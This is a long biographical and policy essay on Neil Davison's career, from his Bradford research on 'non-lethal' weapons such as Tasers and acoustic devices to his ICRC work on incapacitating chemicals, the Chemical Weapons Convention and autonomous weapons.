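# Neil Davison: from research on "non-lethal" weapons to Red Cross policy on autonomous weapons

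## Davison's training, posts and employers

Neil Davison is a biologist by training who has worked on weapons policy since the early 2000s, first as a researcher at the University of Bradford, then as an adviser at the Royal Society in London, and from 2011 at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in Geneva. Much of his work concerns two kinds of weapon that supporters present as more humane than the alternatives. Supporters of "non-lethal" weapons say they let police and soldiers incapacitate people without killing them. Davison keeps the quotation marks because such weapons can kill. The ICRC defines autonomous weapon systems as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Some supporters expect these systems to strike more accurately than soldiers do and so spare civilians.

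Davison studied "non-lethal" weapons at Bradford, where he wrote as an academic, alone or with colleagues, and he published a book on them in 2009. At the ICRC he has led the organisation's part in United Nations debates on autonomous weapons, and he has often explained the ICRC's position, even in articles under his own byline.

### Biology, then peace studies

The Applied Machine Learning Days (AMLD) conference in Lausanne listed Davison among its 2020 speakers as a biologist by initial training with a PhD in Peace Studies. His first degree, his thesis title, the date of his doctorate and the university that awarded it do not appear in that biography, on the author page *Neil Davison* at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, or in the author note to his *'Non-Lethal' Weapons* (2009). He spent years in Bradford's Department of Peace Studies, but that does not establish that he took his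 PhD there.

The earliest dated entry is from 2000, when, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Davison completed training as a biological weapons inspector with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission. The Security Council had set up the commission a few months earlier to check that Iraq had given up its banned weapons. The Bulletin doesn't mention any inspection that he took part in.

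From 2002 to 2007 Davison was a researcher at the Bradford Disarmament Research Centre, where he ran a research programme on "non-lethal" weapons and contributed to projects on chemical and biological arms control. According to the author note in his book, he was lead researcher on "non-lethal" weapons for four years, which is consistent with these dates if he led the programme for four of his five or so years at the university. His publications also fit these dates, from *Research Report No. 4* (2003), written with Lewer, to *The Contemporary Development of 'Non-Lethal' Weapons* (2007), which he wrote alone.

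Bradford opened its Department of Peace Studies in 1973 with money that Quakers had helped raise. The department teaches and researches the causes of war and ways to prevent it, and has no official role in negotiations. Its disarmament centre followed arms control treaties and the science that might strain them. The department's Centre for Conflict Resolution had started the "non-lethal" weapons project in 1995 (Davison and Lewer, 2005, the project's *Research Report No. 7*), before Davison arrived.

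### Two papers on biological weapons

Two of his Bradford papers draw directly on his first discipline. Both appeared in a series of science and technology reports from a Bradford project to strengthen the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons. The treaty has no inspectorate, and its members' long negotiations over a verification system collapsed in 2001, so much of the work of monitoring the science was left to academics.

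The first paper, *Technology and Biological Weapons* (2004), by Nixdorff, Davison and colleagues, examined whether two proposed systems for reviewing risky laboratory experiments would be adequate if the range of possible biological weapons kept growing. A committee under the American geneticist Gerald Fink had proposed that panels of scientists review such experiments, with the most worrying going to a higher level. A group at the University of Maryland wanted a stricter version of this system, and its project on dangerous pathogens commissioned the Bradford paper.

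Nixdorff and colleagues set out the problem with a three-step forecast borrowed from analysts at the US Defense Department. Only a limited number of traditional agents are suited to warfare, so defenders should in time be able to counter all of them. Those agents can be usefully modified in only a limited number of ways, so defenders should eventually catch up with the modified ones too. But as biologists learn how more of the body's processes work, each process becomes a possible target, and a weapon-maker could design an agent to fit it. Defenders then face an open-ended range of threats that they cannot know in advance.

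The argument depends mainly on this last step, which is qualified in the paper with the words "should this prediction prove correct". The first two steps are optimistic, since they assume that defenders will have the time and money to work through everything on the list. But if the third holds, any review system that works from a catalogue of known dangers will lag behind the research it is meant to govern. Nixdorff and colleagues did not decide whether peer review could cope. Their stated aim was to prepare a realistic discussion of that question by surveying several fields of research, from immunology to plant disease. They included research on the nervous system, where incapacitating chemical agents, which disable a person or alter mood or consciousness, also act.

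A year later Davison was the sole author of *The Role of Scientific Discovery* (2005), which examines the advances in biology that made organised biological warfare possible. Armies in the ancient world hurled infected corpses into enemy cities. In the First World War, saboteurs used small cultures of animal disease to attack livestock. The first organised military programmes, aimed at people, animals and plants, began between the wars. Davison linked each development to what biologists had discovered by then. He relied mainly on a volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for the history and built on a 1999 paper by Malcolm Dando, a Bradford specialist in biological weapons, so the report's contribution is to organise familiar history around the science. Its claim is also limited, because a discovery can enable a weapons programme without explaining why a government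 decides to start one. To explain that, a historian would have to look at fear of rivals, secrecy and money.

### The Royal Society

By 2009 Davison was Senior Policy Adviser in the Science Policy Centre of the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of science. According to AMLD, he worked on international security and diplomacy there. His exact starting date is uncertain, but it falls between 2007, when he left Bradford, and June 2009, when his book came out with an author note listing him in the post.

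The centre brought scientific advice to decision-makers. The Royal Society's *Science Policy Centre Prospectus* divides its work into four themes (sustainability, diplomacy, innovation and governance) and lists audiences including ministers and officials in London, business leaders, research funders, the European Commission and UN agencies. The academy already had an established interest in security. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Royal Society*, it had held meetings with scientists from abroad, started studies and published reports, with extensive work on biological weapons and the misuse of research.

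That is close to what Davison had been doing at Bradford, but the biographies do not credit him with any particular report or meeting, so his share in the academy's output from these years remains unclear. In publicity for Davison's book, his publisher quotes Martin Rees, who wrote that it "deserves wide readership". Rees was then President of the Royal Society, Davison's employer.

### Titles at the ICRC

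Davison joined the ICRC in 2011. His job titles there vary from page to page:

- The ICRC's *Neil Davison*, a contributor page on its law and policy blog, has him as Scientific and Policy Adviser in the Legal Division's Arms Unit, beside a post of April 2018.
- AMLD called him a senior adviser in the Arms Unit, Department of International Law and Policy, in 2020.
- In early 2021 the Australian disarmament group SafeGround introduced him in much the same way in an interview, *Stay In Command*.
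- In February 2022 he was Senior Scientific and Policy Adviser in the Arms and Conduct of Hostilities Unit. The title comes from *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapon systems* (2022), a Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement report on a workshop for which he served as rapporteur.
- On 30 October 2023 China Daily ran Davison's *AI's use deserves a humanitarian view* and described him as senior scientific and policy adviser.

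The word "senior" appears in Davison's job title between 2018 and 2020, which may reflect a promotion, but two undated pages make that less certain. Just Security's *Neil Davison* omits the word, yet credits him with ten years of representing the ICRC in disarmament talks. If he began that work when he joined, the page dates from 2021 or later. SIPRI's *Neil Davison* gives his title as "senior adviser".

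The China Daily article, the latest of these pages with a firm date, supports his title only as of October 2023. The department name in his older biographies is probably out of date, because the ICRC (2026) chart for June 2026 lists the relevant director as responsible for "International Law, Movement and Partnerships".

Davison appears throughout as an adviser, never as head of the unit. Kathleen Lawand held that post in April 2016, when she spoke in London on the subject of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons systems*. Laurent Gisel was Head of Arms and Conduct of Hostilities when he delivered the statement that the ICRC published as *UN General Assembly 80th session* in 2025. Davison's title also differs from those of the lawyers he worked with. At the 2022 workshop, Maya Brehm of the same unit was a "Legal Adviser", while Davison covered science and policy.

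### What the ICRC and its Arms Unit do

The ICRC is a humanitarian organisation that works in war zones and stays neutral between the parties. Unlike most charities, it has a role in treaty law. In the Geneva Conventions of 1949, states gave it tasks such as visiting prisoners of war. It describes itself as the guardian of international humanitarian law, a phrase that Davison used in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an explainer for the ICRC's website. States make the law and punish those who break it. The ICRC can do neither, but it tries to persuade states, sometimes in public and often in private.

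The unit works on much more than new technology. A working paper that the ICRC (2025) submitted to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee covers explosive weapons in towns and cities, cluster munitions, landmines, arms transfers, and nuclear, biological and chemical disarmament. In the SafeGround interview, Davison said that in this work the ICRC looks at the risks a weapon poses to civilians and to fighters who are out of action, and at whether the weapon or its use is compatible with the law. There is field evidence on old weapons but little on new ones, so staff have to estimate the foreseeable effects of a new weapon. He warned that claims about new weapons often rest on unrealistic scenarios and are not borne out in practice. He had probably dealt with many such claims in his research on "non-lethal" weapons.

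Davison's work for the ICRC also includes diplomacy. He spoke at the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, a Chinese security conference, in 2019, and wrote the China Daily article before a second visit. The ICRC published a fuller version on its website as *A humanitarian perspective on military AI*. Both versions contain first-person remarks, but they attribute the policy positions to the ICRC, which urges states to adopt new rules and welcomes China's initiatives.

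### The law and the two treaties

International humanitarian law, or the law of war, limits how all sides fight, regardless of who was right to fight. It protects people who are not fighting or have stopped, such as civilians, the wounded and prisoners. Davison explained its main rules on attacks for SafeGround. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at legitimate military targets. Proportionality means that the danger to civilians must not be out of scale with the military advantage. Precautions include being able to cancel or suspend an attack when circumstances change. He stressed that these judgements depend on the particular attack. A bridge that carries army supplies may be a lawful target when it is empty at dawn, but not an hour later, when a column of refugees is crossing.

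The same body of law restricts weapons themselves. The ICRC (2026) wrote in a position paper that a weapon is unlawful if its users cannot reliably direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. These rules apply in armed conflict, while human rights law and national law govern police use of force in peacetime. This difference matters for "non-lethal" weapons because soldiers and police may carry the same device. States have also written treaties on particular weapons, and two of them recur throughout Davison's career.

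The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its members to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose the treaty permits and has it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Medicine, industry and law enforcement, including riot control, are permitted purposes. Police may therefore use riot control agents such as tear gas, which irritate the senses and whose effects pass soon after exposure ends, but armies may not use them as a method of warfare. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2024), which includes the ICRC, describes the prohibition on chemical weapons as "absolute". This is consistent with the tear gas exception, because the treaty does not class a chemical held for a permitted purpose as a weapon. The treaty leaves room for argument over which other chemicals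 police may use, and Davison encountered this argument both at Bradford and in Geneva.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty, has a main text that covers scope and membership, and separate protocols that contain the bans and limits. A state must accept at least two protocols to join. The protocols cover mines and incendiary weapons, among others, and states can add one when a new weapon worries them. In 1995 they added Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, which the ICRC cites as an example of a weapon banned before it had spread.

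States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014, and since 2017 through a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite its name, the group's members are states, and the delegates speak for their governments. It works by consensus, so one state can hold up the rest. Its latest mandate required it to submit a final report to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference. States had scheduled the conference for November 2026, according to the *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

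## Bradford research on "non-lethal" weapons and the 2009 book

Researchers at Bradford had doubts about "non-lethal" weapons before Davison joined them. Nick Lewer, who directed the university's Centre for Conflict Resolution, co-wrote a 1997 book on the subject, subtitled *A Fatal Attraction?*, and later wrote an essay with "Wishful Thinking" in its title. Lewer and Malcolm Dando directed the Bradford Non-Lethal Weapons Research Project, and Davison was coordinating it by December 2003.

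### The project and its sources

The project's staff tracked which laboratories and companies were developing the weapons, what the weapons did to people, and how police and soldiers used them. They also followed military doctrine and examined the consequences for arms treaties and ethics. Davison and Lewer explained in their 2003 report that a grant from the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, a Quaker foundation, allowed the project to plan three years of expansion. The staff wanted a public bibliography, a network of campaign groups in Britain and Europe, and a seminar where manufacturers would meet politicians, police, soldiers and journalists.

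Davison and Lewer worked from open sources such as police committee papers, trial evaluations, scientific conference papers, press reports and memos that campaigners had obtained under freedom of information law. They acknowledged that this method was limited, because much of the research was classified and the US National Academy of Sciences had held back many of the documents that its own panel on the weapons had collected. When a programme disappeared from public sources, they often couldn't tell whether its sponsors had abandoned it or made it secret. The method also tilted their work towards the United States, which led the field and released more information than Britain.

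Davison and Lewer had planned three reports a year. They managed five between December 2003 and 2006:

- *Research Report No. 4* caught up on more than two years of developments.
- Davison and Lewer (2004), in *Research Report 5*, reviewed British and American policy papers, including one from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that wanted a bigger Pentagon programme.
- *Research Report No. 6* (2004) covered new weapons and delivery systems that had seemed like science fiction a few years earlier.
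- *Research Report No. 7* dealt at length with the Taser and with the abuse of prisoners.
- Davison and Lewer (2006), in *Research Report No. 8*, took up a proposal to give Tasers to many more British police officers.

Davison then wrote three Occasional Papers alone, each covering one period. *The Early History of "Non-Lethal" Weapons* (2006) covers the period from the 1960s, when police and policymakers first grouped several quite different weapons under one name, to 1989. *The Development of 'Non-Lethal' Weapons During the 1990's* (2007) continues to 1999, and the third paper continues to 2006. The first three historical chapters of his book *'Non-Lethal' Weapons* have almost the same titles and cover the same periods. He added chapters on chemical and biochemical weapons, directed energy weapons (lasers and beams of radio waves, microwaves or millimetre waves) and acoustic weapons. Palgrave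 Macmillan published the book in June 2009, with a foreword by Paul Rogers, a Bradford colleague.

### An argument over a name

By the mid-1990s military and police commentators were using "non-lethal weapons" as a single term for tear gas, rubber bullets and devices that existed only on paper, according to Article 36's *Introduction* to a study of pain weapons. The Pentagon made the term official in a policy directive of July 1996, described in the Department of Defense's *Non-Lethal Weapons in DoD*. The official definition, which Lewer quoted in his *Introduction* to a collection of essays, covers weapons "explicitly designed and primarily employed" to incapacitate people or equipment while minimising deaths, permanent injuries and unwanted damage. This definition depends mainly on what designers and users intend, so a weapon that sometimes kills can still meet it.

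In an overview article of early 2005, Lewer and Davison considered whether "less lethal" would be more accurate than "non-lethal". They agreed that nobody could guarantee that a weapon would never kill, but they kept "non-lethal" because they thought it had a "useful generic function". Their definition was stricter than the Pentagon's. It required the weapons to be discriminate, to cause no unnecessary suffering, to have temporary and reversible effects, and either to offer an alternative to lethal force or to raise the threshold for using it.

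A weapon has to meet those criteria to be called "non-lethal", and much of Davison's later work can be read as a check on whether weapons met them. By December 2006 he was putting the term in quotation marks in his titles. In his paper on the 1990s, he cited the legal scholar David Fidler, who had found that advocates and sceptics disagreed about the name itself. Advocates thought it captured what was new and humane about the technology, while sceptics objected that it gave a weapon moral status because of how it worked, before anyone had asked why, where and how people would use it.

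Davison took the sceptics' side in the book. He opened by referring to "so-called 'non-lethal' weapons", questioned the benign intent behind them, and returned to the terminology in his conclusion. In 2005 he had accepted "non-lethal" as a workable category, subject to conditions, but by 2009 he regarded the name as part of the problem. The change is easy to exaggerate, because he and Lewer had already warned of "technologies of political control" and his facts about particular weapons did not change much.

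### What police and soldiers want

Davison's argument in the book starts from a difference between the two main groups that use "non-lethal" weapons. Police forces want to kill fewer people when they use force. Military planners tend to see these weapons as additions to lethal ones, as Russell Brown (2009) explained in a review for Times Higher Education. Soldiers who can stun or sedate an enemy may find it easier to shoot him afterwards. Brown cited the 2002 Moscow theatre siege, where Russian forces gassed hostage-takers and then killed them.

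Procurement plans fit this account. In 2003 Davison and Lewer reported that the military was attracted to directed energy because a single device might be "tunable" from non-lethal to lethal. The US Marine Corps called this "rheostatic", after the dial that dims a light. Such a device would be a lethal weapon with lower settings, and the label "non-lethal" would describe only the setting in use.

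The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, counted more than 50 research and development efforts in the Pentagon's joint programme between 1997 and 2009, at a cost of at least $386 million. Yet few weapons based on new technology had reached troops in large numbers. The police became the main buyers, mostly of the Taser.

### The Taser

A Taser fires two barbs that trail thin wires and catch in a person's skin or clothing. Current runs through the wires and incapacitates the person for as long as the officer holds down the trigger. Models from the early 2000s had a range of about six metres.

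British police began a twelve-month trial of the Taser in April 2003, in London and four other force areas. Officers could use it only where a commander had authorised firearms. The trial had a reasonable basis. The Police Complaints Authority had reviewed 24 firearms incidents from 1998 to 2001 and judged that a Taser might have been an option in 14 of them. But one of its concerns was that "less lethal" weapons would generally lower the threshold at which police used weapons.

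Davison and Lewer reported the results of the trial's first six months. Officers deployed the Taser in 30 incidents, one of which involved a dog, and made an arrest in each of the other 29. They discharged it only six times, and in three cases one discharge was not enough. The first use, in August 2003, was against an armed man after a plastic baton round had failed to stop him. Supporters could fairly say that drawing the Taser usually ended an incident without a shock. But because the rules limited the Taser to firearms incidents, the trial could not show how officers would use it once those rules loosened, and some of those taking part already wanted to use it more widely.

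Pressure to loosen the restrictions on police Taser use came quickly. In July 2005 the Home Office minister Hazel Blears called the Taser a dangerous weapon that was not appropriate for wider use. Davison and Lewer recorded in 2006 that senior officers had since argued publicly that every officer on the beat should have one. They described the proposal as scaling up the visible arming of British police, and reported opponents' fear that officers would use more force overall. In May 2007 DOMILL (2007), the government's medical advisers on these weapons, set out a plan to let firearms officers and specially trained units use Tasers at incidents that did not meet the firearms criteria. The Home Office extended police use in December 2008, according to Prospect's *Don't kill me* (2009).

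According to Brown's summary, Davison's central claim about policing is that regular use had turned "non-lethal" weapons from an alternative to lethal force into a response to mere non-compliance. This goes further than the British policy of 2007, which still required violence, or a threat of it, serious enough for officers to need force. The American evidence is stronger. Davison and Lewer examined a Pentagon draft of March 2005 on the treatment of detainees, which sorted force into five levels. It authorised electronic stun devices at level three, against a prisoner who braced or pulled away without trying to hurt anyone. Lethal force came at level five, so a stun device used at level three replaced a joint lock rather than a gun.

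US interrogators at a detention facility near Baghdad airport saw prisoners arrive with burn marks on their backs. A Pentagon spokesman later said that four people had received administrative punishment for excessive force, in particular the unauthorised use of a Taser. Davison and Lewer thought a Taser had likely caused the burns but noted that nobody had corroborated this. They asked police and military authorities to record who carried each weapon and when, where and how it was fired.

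The medical evidence was thin too. British government scientists judged in the early 2000s that the risk of death or serious injury from one Taser model appeared low, but found that the manufacturers had little experimental evidence and that peer-reviewed studies were even scarcer. Amnesty International drew attention to deaths that followed Taser use. A US military centre concluded in March 2005 that the weapon was relatively safe and needed further research, while Taser International denied that the weapon had directly caused the deaths. Several American police forces suspended or slowed their purchases. Davison and Lewer wrote that "the controversy continues". They were right not to take a side, since a death after a shock may have several causes and few independent researchers had studied the question.

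### Lasers, microwave beams and sound

Davison complained that the developers of most of the newer technologies had promised far more than they delivered. The US military's Active Denial System, unveiled in 2001, is a vehicle-mounted device that projects a beam of millimetre waves, heating people's skin until they flee. Its developers hoped it would work beyond the range of small arms, about 750 metres. The risk of injury depends largely on how long the exposure lasts, and Davison and Lewer asked what would happen to a person who could not get out of the way. According to an article on Longreads, the Pentagon later claimed that 11,000 tests on people had produced only two second-degree burns. That is reassuring for people who are free to step aside, but it is much weaker evidence of safety for someone trapped in a crowd or lying injured.

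High-power microwave weapons target electronics. A pulse that disables an enemy's radio may also disable hospital equipment or a pacemaker, so a weapon with no direct effect on the body can still kill. Low-power "dazzling" lasers temporarily obscure a person's sight, but there were worries about lasting eye damage. One planned high-energy laser weapon, the Pulsed Energy Projectile, would create a small burst of plasma at the target's surface, sending a pressure wave into the body to cause pain and temporary paralysis. It was still at an early stage when Lewer and Davison described it in 2005.

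Davison became much more critical of acoustic weapons. In 2005 he and Lewer wrote that the technology was beginning to mature, and they repeated the argument that infrasound, sound too low to hear, could cause nausea and bowel spasms. The physicist Altmann (2001) had already cast doubt on this in *Acoustic weapons*, which reviewed the effects of intense sound on people and found that infrasound did not have the drastic effects that journalists described. In his 2009 book Davison wrote of "perpetuating myths" and called acoustic weapons a failed enterprise.

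The device that did spread, the Long Range Acoustic Device, is essentially a very powerful loudspeaker. US forces used it widely in Iraq, and New York police bought two in 2004. Its main purpose was to carry spoken warnings up to a kilometre, but at four metres it could reach 130 decibels, loud enough to risk hearing loss after a very short exposure. This risk made it important whether the device was classified as a weapon. Davison and Lewer reported in 2004 that the Council on Foreign Relations had insisted that devices such as dazzlers and bullhorns were "not weapons but non-lethal capabilities". Davison discussed acoustic devices under the heading "legal evasion". If officials accept the Council's description, they can avoid the legal review that a new weapon ought to receive.

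### Advocates and secrecy

In the early 1990s the futurologists Alvin and Heidi Toffler, the writers Chris and Janet Morris, and the former US special forces officer John Alexander urged the American military to adopt "non-lethal warfare". According to a critical account published by Statewatch, a civil liberties group, the nuclear weapons laboratories were looking for new work after the Cold War and welcomed the idea. In Somalia a US Marine general, Anthony Zinni, asked for "non-lethal" weapons at short notice, and the deaths at the Waco siege in 1993 led American officials to look for alternatives for the police.

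Enthusiasm for "non-lethal" weapons came with secrecy from the beginning. In a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Richard Kokoski quoted a 1991 Pentagon draft that called the weapons "a more civilised means to achieve political ends". The Pentagon decided to put more effort into them and to make the work more secret. As a result, the public heard a lot about humane intentions but had little data with which to check them.

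Alexander was still making the case for "non-lethal" weapons in May 2009, at a symposium on them in Germany. He told Prospect that weapons designed to minimise permanent injury offered a better route to a peaceful world than deadly force. He and other enthusiasts believed that the search for such weapons had only begun. According to the magazine, they usually replied to critics that people exaggerate the deaths and ignore the lives saved.

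The reply deserves an answer, because a police officer with only a gun has worse choices than one who also has a Taser. Davison answered by looking at what the weapons had done and who was vouching for them. A Taser can be credited with saving a life only where the officer would otherwise have fired a gun. The 14 incidents that the Police Complaints Authority identified support Alexander's side, though they rest on judgements made after the event. Shocks given to people whom no officer would have shot are additional force and have to be counted separately. Those vouching for the weapons often had a commercial interest in them, and Taser International alone had revenue of $92.8 million in 2008. The safety studies often came from the manufacturers, and Davison called some of the advocacy disingenuous.

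### The blinding laser ban and preventive arms control

Lasers that permanently blind soldiers are the clearest example of why a weapon that doesn't kill isn't necessarily humane. In response to them, states adopted Protocol IV to the CCW in 1995, and it entered into force in 1998. The protocol bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to people looking with the naked eye or through ordinary glasses. Parties must also take feasible precautions against blinding people with other lasers, including by training their troops. The protocol does not cover blindness caused incidentally by lawful uses, such as aiming a laser at an optical sight, and it does not ban dazzlers, whose effect is meant to be temporary.

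Most weapons bans have followed years of casualties, but states agreed to ban blinding lasers before armies had come to depend on them. With that precedent, Davison asked in his conclusion whether preventive arms control, meaning limits agreed before a weapon spreads, might be possible for directed energy weapons in general. He had reason to leave the question open, because the harm from a heat beam or a plasma burst is harder to define in a treaty than blindness, particularly when the test results are secret. He thought the effort to develop acoustic weapons was simply misguided. His sharpest legal concern was with chemicals, where he feared a revival of chemical and biological weapons under a gentler name.

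### Reception

Brown called the book "exhaustively researched" and praised it for drawing scattered material into a readable chronological account. He considered the lowered threshold for police use of force its most relevant insight for Western democracies, and he extended the point beyond arms control to the rule of law. He did not challenge Davison's evidence or present the advocates' case, so his review is more useful for understanding the book's argument than for assessing it.

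Palgrave Macmillan's page for the book carries other praise, which needs more caution because a publisher chooses what to quote. Besides Martin Rees, the endorsers were Hans Blix, the former UN weapons inspector, who expected the book to become the standard text, and David Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown University. Koplow's blurb is perhaps the most interesting, because he had written his own book on whether such weapons might have helped in five recent confrontations. In short review extracts on the page, *New Scientist* praises Davison for exposing the "corrosive role of vested interest lobby groups", and David Hambling, writing in *Wired*, predicts that the book will not go down well with the Pentagon's non-lethal weapons directorate or with Taser International.

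## Incapacitating chemicals, from the Bradford report to the ICRC's position

In October 2002 gunmen held about 900 people hostage in Moscow's Dubrovka Theatre. Russian special forces pumped a chemical into the auditorium, incapacitating both gunmen and hostages, and then killed the gunmen. According to the ICRC's September 2012 policy paper *Toxic Chemicals as Weapons for Law Enforcement*, 129 hostages also died in the siege and survivors were left with permanent disabilities. Twelve years after the siege, openDemocracy reported that Russia still refused to disclose what it had used.

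Most of the hostages in Moscow survived, which helps the case for letting states use drugs as "non-lethal" weapons, but about one in seven died. The ICRC's *Incapacitating Chemical Agents* (2010), the report of an expert meeting, put the lethality of firearms in combat at 15 to 25 per cent, only just above the Moscow figure. One siege can't establish a death rate for these weapons, but this one makes it hard to defend calling them non-lethal.

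In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the hostages' right to life by planning and carrying out the rescue badly. The judges did not find that using the chemical was itself a violation, because they accepted that the authorities had not meant to kill. The ICRC doubted this part of the ruling. The Court never learned which chemical the forces had used, so it could not easily judge whether officials should have foreseen the deaths. The ruling also depends on intention, as the Pentagon's definition of a "non-lethal" weapon does.

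### The 2007 report and the book

Davison followed incapacitating chemicals at Bradford before he wrote about them at length. The Bradford Non-Lethal Weapons Research Project's *Research Report 7* (2005) had a short section on "biochemical incapacitating agents". In August 2007 the university's disarmament centre published his report *"Off the Rocker" and "On the Floor": The Continued Development of Biochemical Incapacitating Weapons*. The ICRC later described it as covering both Cold War programmes and contemporary ones, so governments were still interested in drugs as weapons after the Cold War had ended and the Chemical Weapons Convention was in place.

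The ICRC summarized this history in 2012. From the late 1940s, weapons researchers looked for chemicals that would disable people for hours or days with little risk of death. They failed because some drugs disordered the mind unpredictably, while others worked but were too dangerous. The two phrases in Davison's title seem to match these two groups. States adopted the Convention in 1993, but by then armies were taking on police work and police forces counter-terrorism. Research on anaesthetic and sedative drugs continued, now with law enforcement as its stated purpose.

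In his 2009 book, Davison gave particular attention to drugs as incapacitating weapons. The ICRC cited two pages of it for reports of military interest in them. The Convention allows such weapons, if at all, only for law enforcement, so military interest is a reason to check any claim that they are meant for that purpose.

### Anaesthesia without an anaesthetist

Hospitals use similar drugs safely every day, but the ICRC pointed out in 2010 that this safety, which can make a safe knock-out weapon sound plausible, comes largely from the care given with the drug. The patient fasts beforehand to reduce the risk of inhaling stomach contents. The anaesthetist works out a dose from the patient's weight, medical history and other medicines. Staff watch the patient's heart and oxygen levels, have countermeasures ready, and continue monitoring after the patient wakes.

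Nobody can ensure that everyone in a room full of strangers receives a dose that incapacitates without killing. The chemical spreads unevenly, and people of different ages, weights and states of health react differently to the same exposure. An amount that disables the strongest person present may kill the weakest. People who lose consciousness fall, their airways can become blocked, and many need help with breathing at once. The ICRC also noted that the effect is not instant, so hostage-takers have time to use their weapons, and they may have brought protection that their hostages lack.

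In 2010 the ICRC left open whether better science could make incapacitating chemical weapons safe. It reported that some experts thought researchers might in time develop a consistently non-lethal agent, perhaps by combining it with an antidote, and it warned against assuming that what looked impossible would remain so. By September 2012 the ICRC had taken the firmer view that no such weapon was safe and that foreseeable advances would not make one safe.

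The Royal Society's *Brain Waves Module 3* (2012), a report on neuroscience and conflict, had reached a similar but narrower conclusion that February. Its working group judged that an "absolutely safe" combination of agent and delivery system was not technically feasible. No police weapon, including the baton, is absolutely safe. The finding undermines the name "non-lethal", but a government could still argue for using such a weapon if it would kill fewer hostages than an assault.

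### The law-enforcement exemption

The Convention covers drugs described as non-lethal because it defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, permanent harm or "temporary incapacitation". The dispute is about the exemption for "law enforcement including domestic riot control". The word "including" suggests that law enforcement is the wider category, but riot control agents are the only chemicals for police use that the Convention defines.

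Governments and lawyers have read this in two ways. On the narrow reading, riot control agents are the only toxic chemicals police may use as weapons. On the broad reading, police may also use other toxic chemicals that are not on Schedule 1, the treaty's most restrictive list. The broad reading has some support in the treaty's wording. The ICRC (2013) argued for the narrow reading, telling a conference of the treaty's members that the negotiators had not envisaged the use of other toxic chemicals as weapons and that such use would undermine the treaty's object and purpose.

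Other law narrows the gap. The Biological Weapons Convention has no law-enforcement exemption, and the UN drug treaties limit many of the relevant drugs to medical and scientific uses. Under human rights law, police may use potentially lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, and a chemical released into a room also endangers the people they are trying to save. The ICRC concluded that these rules left "little room, if any" for chemicals other than riot control agents, but it stopped short of declaring that existing law already banned them all.

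### Hostage rescue and its price

Supporters of these weapons point to situations where police have few good choices, such as a hostage-taker surrounded by captives, a prison riot, or a dangerous person whom officers need to arrest without shooting. The ICRC acknowledged in 2010 that there might be "cogent arguments" for an agent that was consistently non-lethal. It cited John Alexander among those who wanted such technology for places where fighters and civilians are hard to tell apart. The US Justice Department's research institute had paid for work on whether police could use sedatives.

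Opponents reply that the agent that supporters describe does not exist, and they dispute that drugs would replace bullets. The ICRC observed that people flee from tear gas but collapse under an incapacitating chemical. It also observed that some promoters present these chemicals as a way to make it easier to use force afterwards, which is how Russian forces used theirs in Moscow.

Another concern is that such weapons would spread once special police units had them. The ICRC expected other forces and other countries to want them, followed in time by armed groups and criminals. A laboratory developing drugs for the police would also learn much that is useful for war, and outsiders would struggle to tell this work from military research. MercatorNet's *Will chemical weapons proliferate?* quotes the British Medical Association's warning in May 2007 that using existing drugs as weapons meant "knowingly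 moving towards the top of a 'slippery slope'".

The slippery-slope argument rests on a prediction, and a government could respond by keeping the weapons under tight police control. That is hardest in a civil war or on a peacekeeping mission, where soldiers may have to control a crowd and fight on the same day. The ICRC also had a precedent in past wars, where the use of riot control and harassing agents had led to the use of classical chemical weapons. The slippery-slope argument seems stronger than the argument from deaths alone, because it would still apply if someone invented a safer drug.

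### Davison at Montreux

The ICRC had followed the issue for years, and in 2008 and 2009 it consulted states and individuals on how to pursue it. Switzerland and Pakistan had raised it with the treaty's other members without getting a formal discussion. From 24 to 26 March 2010 the ICRC brought 33 government and independent experts to Montreux, Switzerland.

Davison attended the meeting before he joined the ICRC. The ICRC's report of the meeting lists him among the individual experts, in his Royal Society post, and cites both his 2007 report and his book. Malcolm Dando, Graham Pearson and Michael Crowley, all from Bradford, also attended, as did Peter Herby, then head of the ICRC's Arms Unit.

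Davison was not one of the speakers. The discussions took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so the report does not show what he contributed. It does show that the ICRC knew and used his research, but not whether that research led to his job there.

The ICRC closed the meeting by listing its concerns. It could not identify any agent that police could use on groups of people without causing a significant level of deaths. It also worried that governments would need health professionals to keep deaths down, and that these professionals' ethics might forbid them to help. At this stage it asked states only to give the subject more attention.

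### From a warning to a position

The Royal Society's 2012 report made more specific requests. Its working group wanted the British government to explain an "apparent recent shift" in how it interpreted the law-enforcement exemption, and the treaty's members to settle the status of incapacitating agents at their 2013 Review Conference. Dando was a member of the group, and Robin Coupland, a medical adviser at the ICRC, was one of the reviewers. Davison had left for Geneva by then, and the Royal Society does not list him among the members, staff or reviewers, so his former post at the Society is no reason to credit him with the report.

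The ICRC held a second expert meeting in April 2012, which gave more attention to policing, human rights and policy choices. According to the ICRC's *Incapacitating Chemical Agents* (2013), 31 government experts from 13 states took part. The policy paper followed in September. On 6 February 2013 the ICRC (2013) announced its position that states should limit toxic chemicals as weapons for law enforcement "exclusively to riot control agents".

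The ICRC asked every state to adopt that limit as policy and then put it into national law, with a ban on research, development, production and stockpiling as well as use. It also asked states to observe a moratorium until the law was ready and to promote the same approach internationally. This went well beyond the request of 2010. It did not depend on proving the broad reading of the treaty wrong, because a government could think the treaty allowed such weapons and still decide not to have them.

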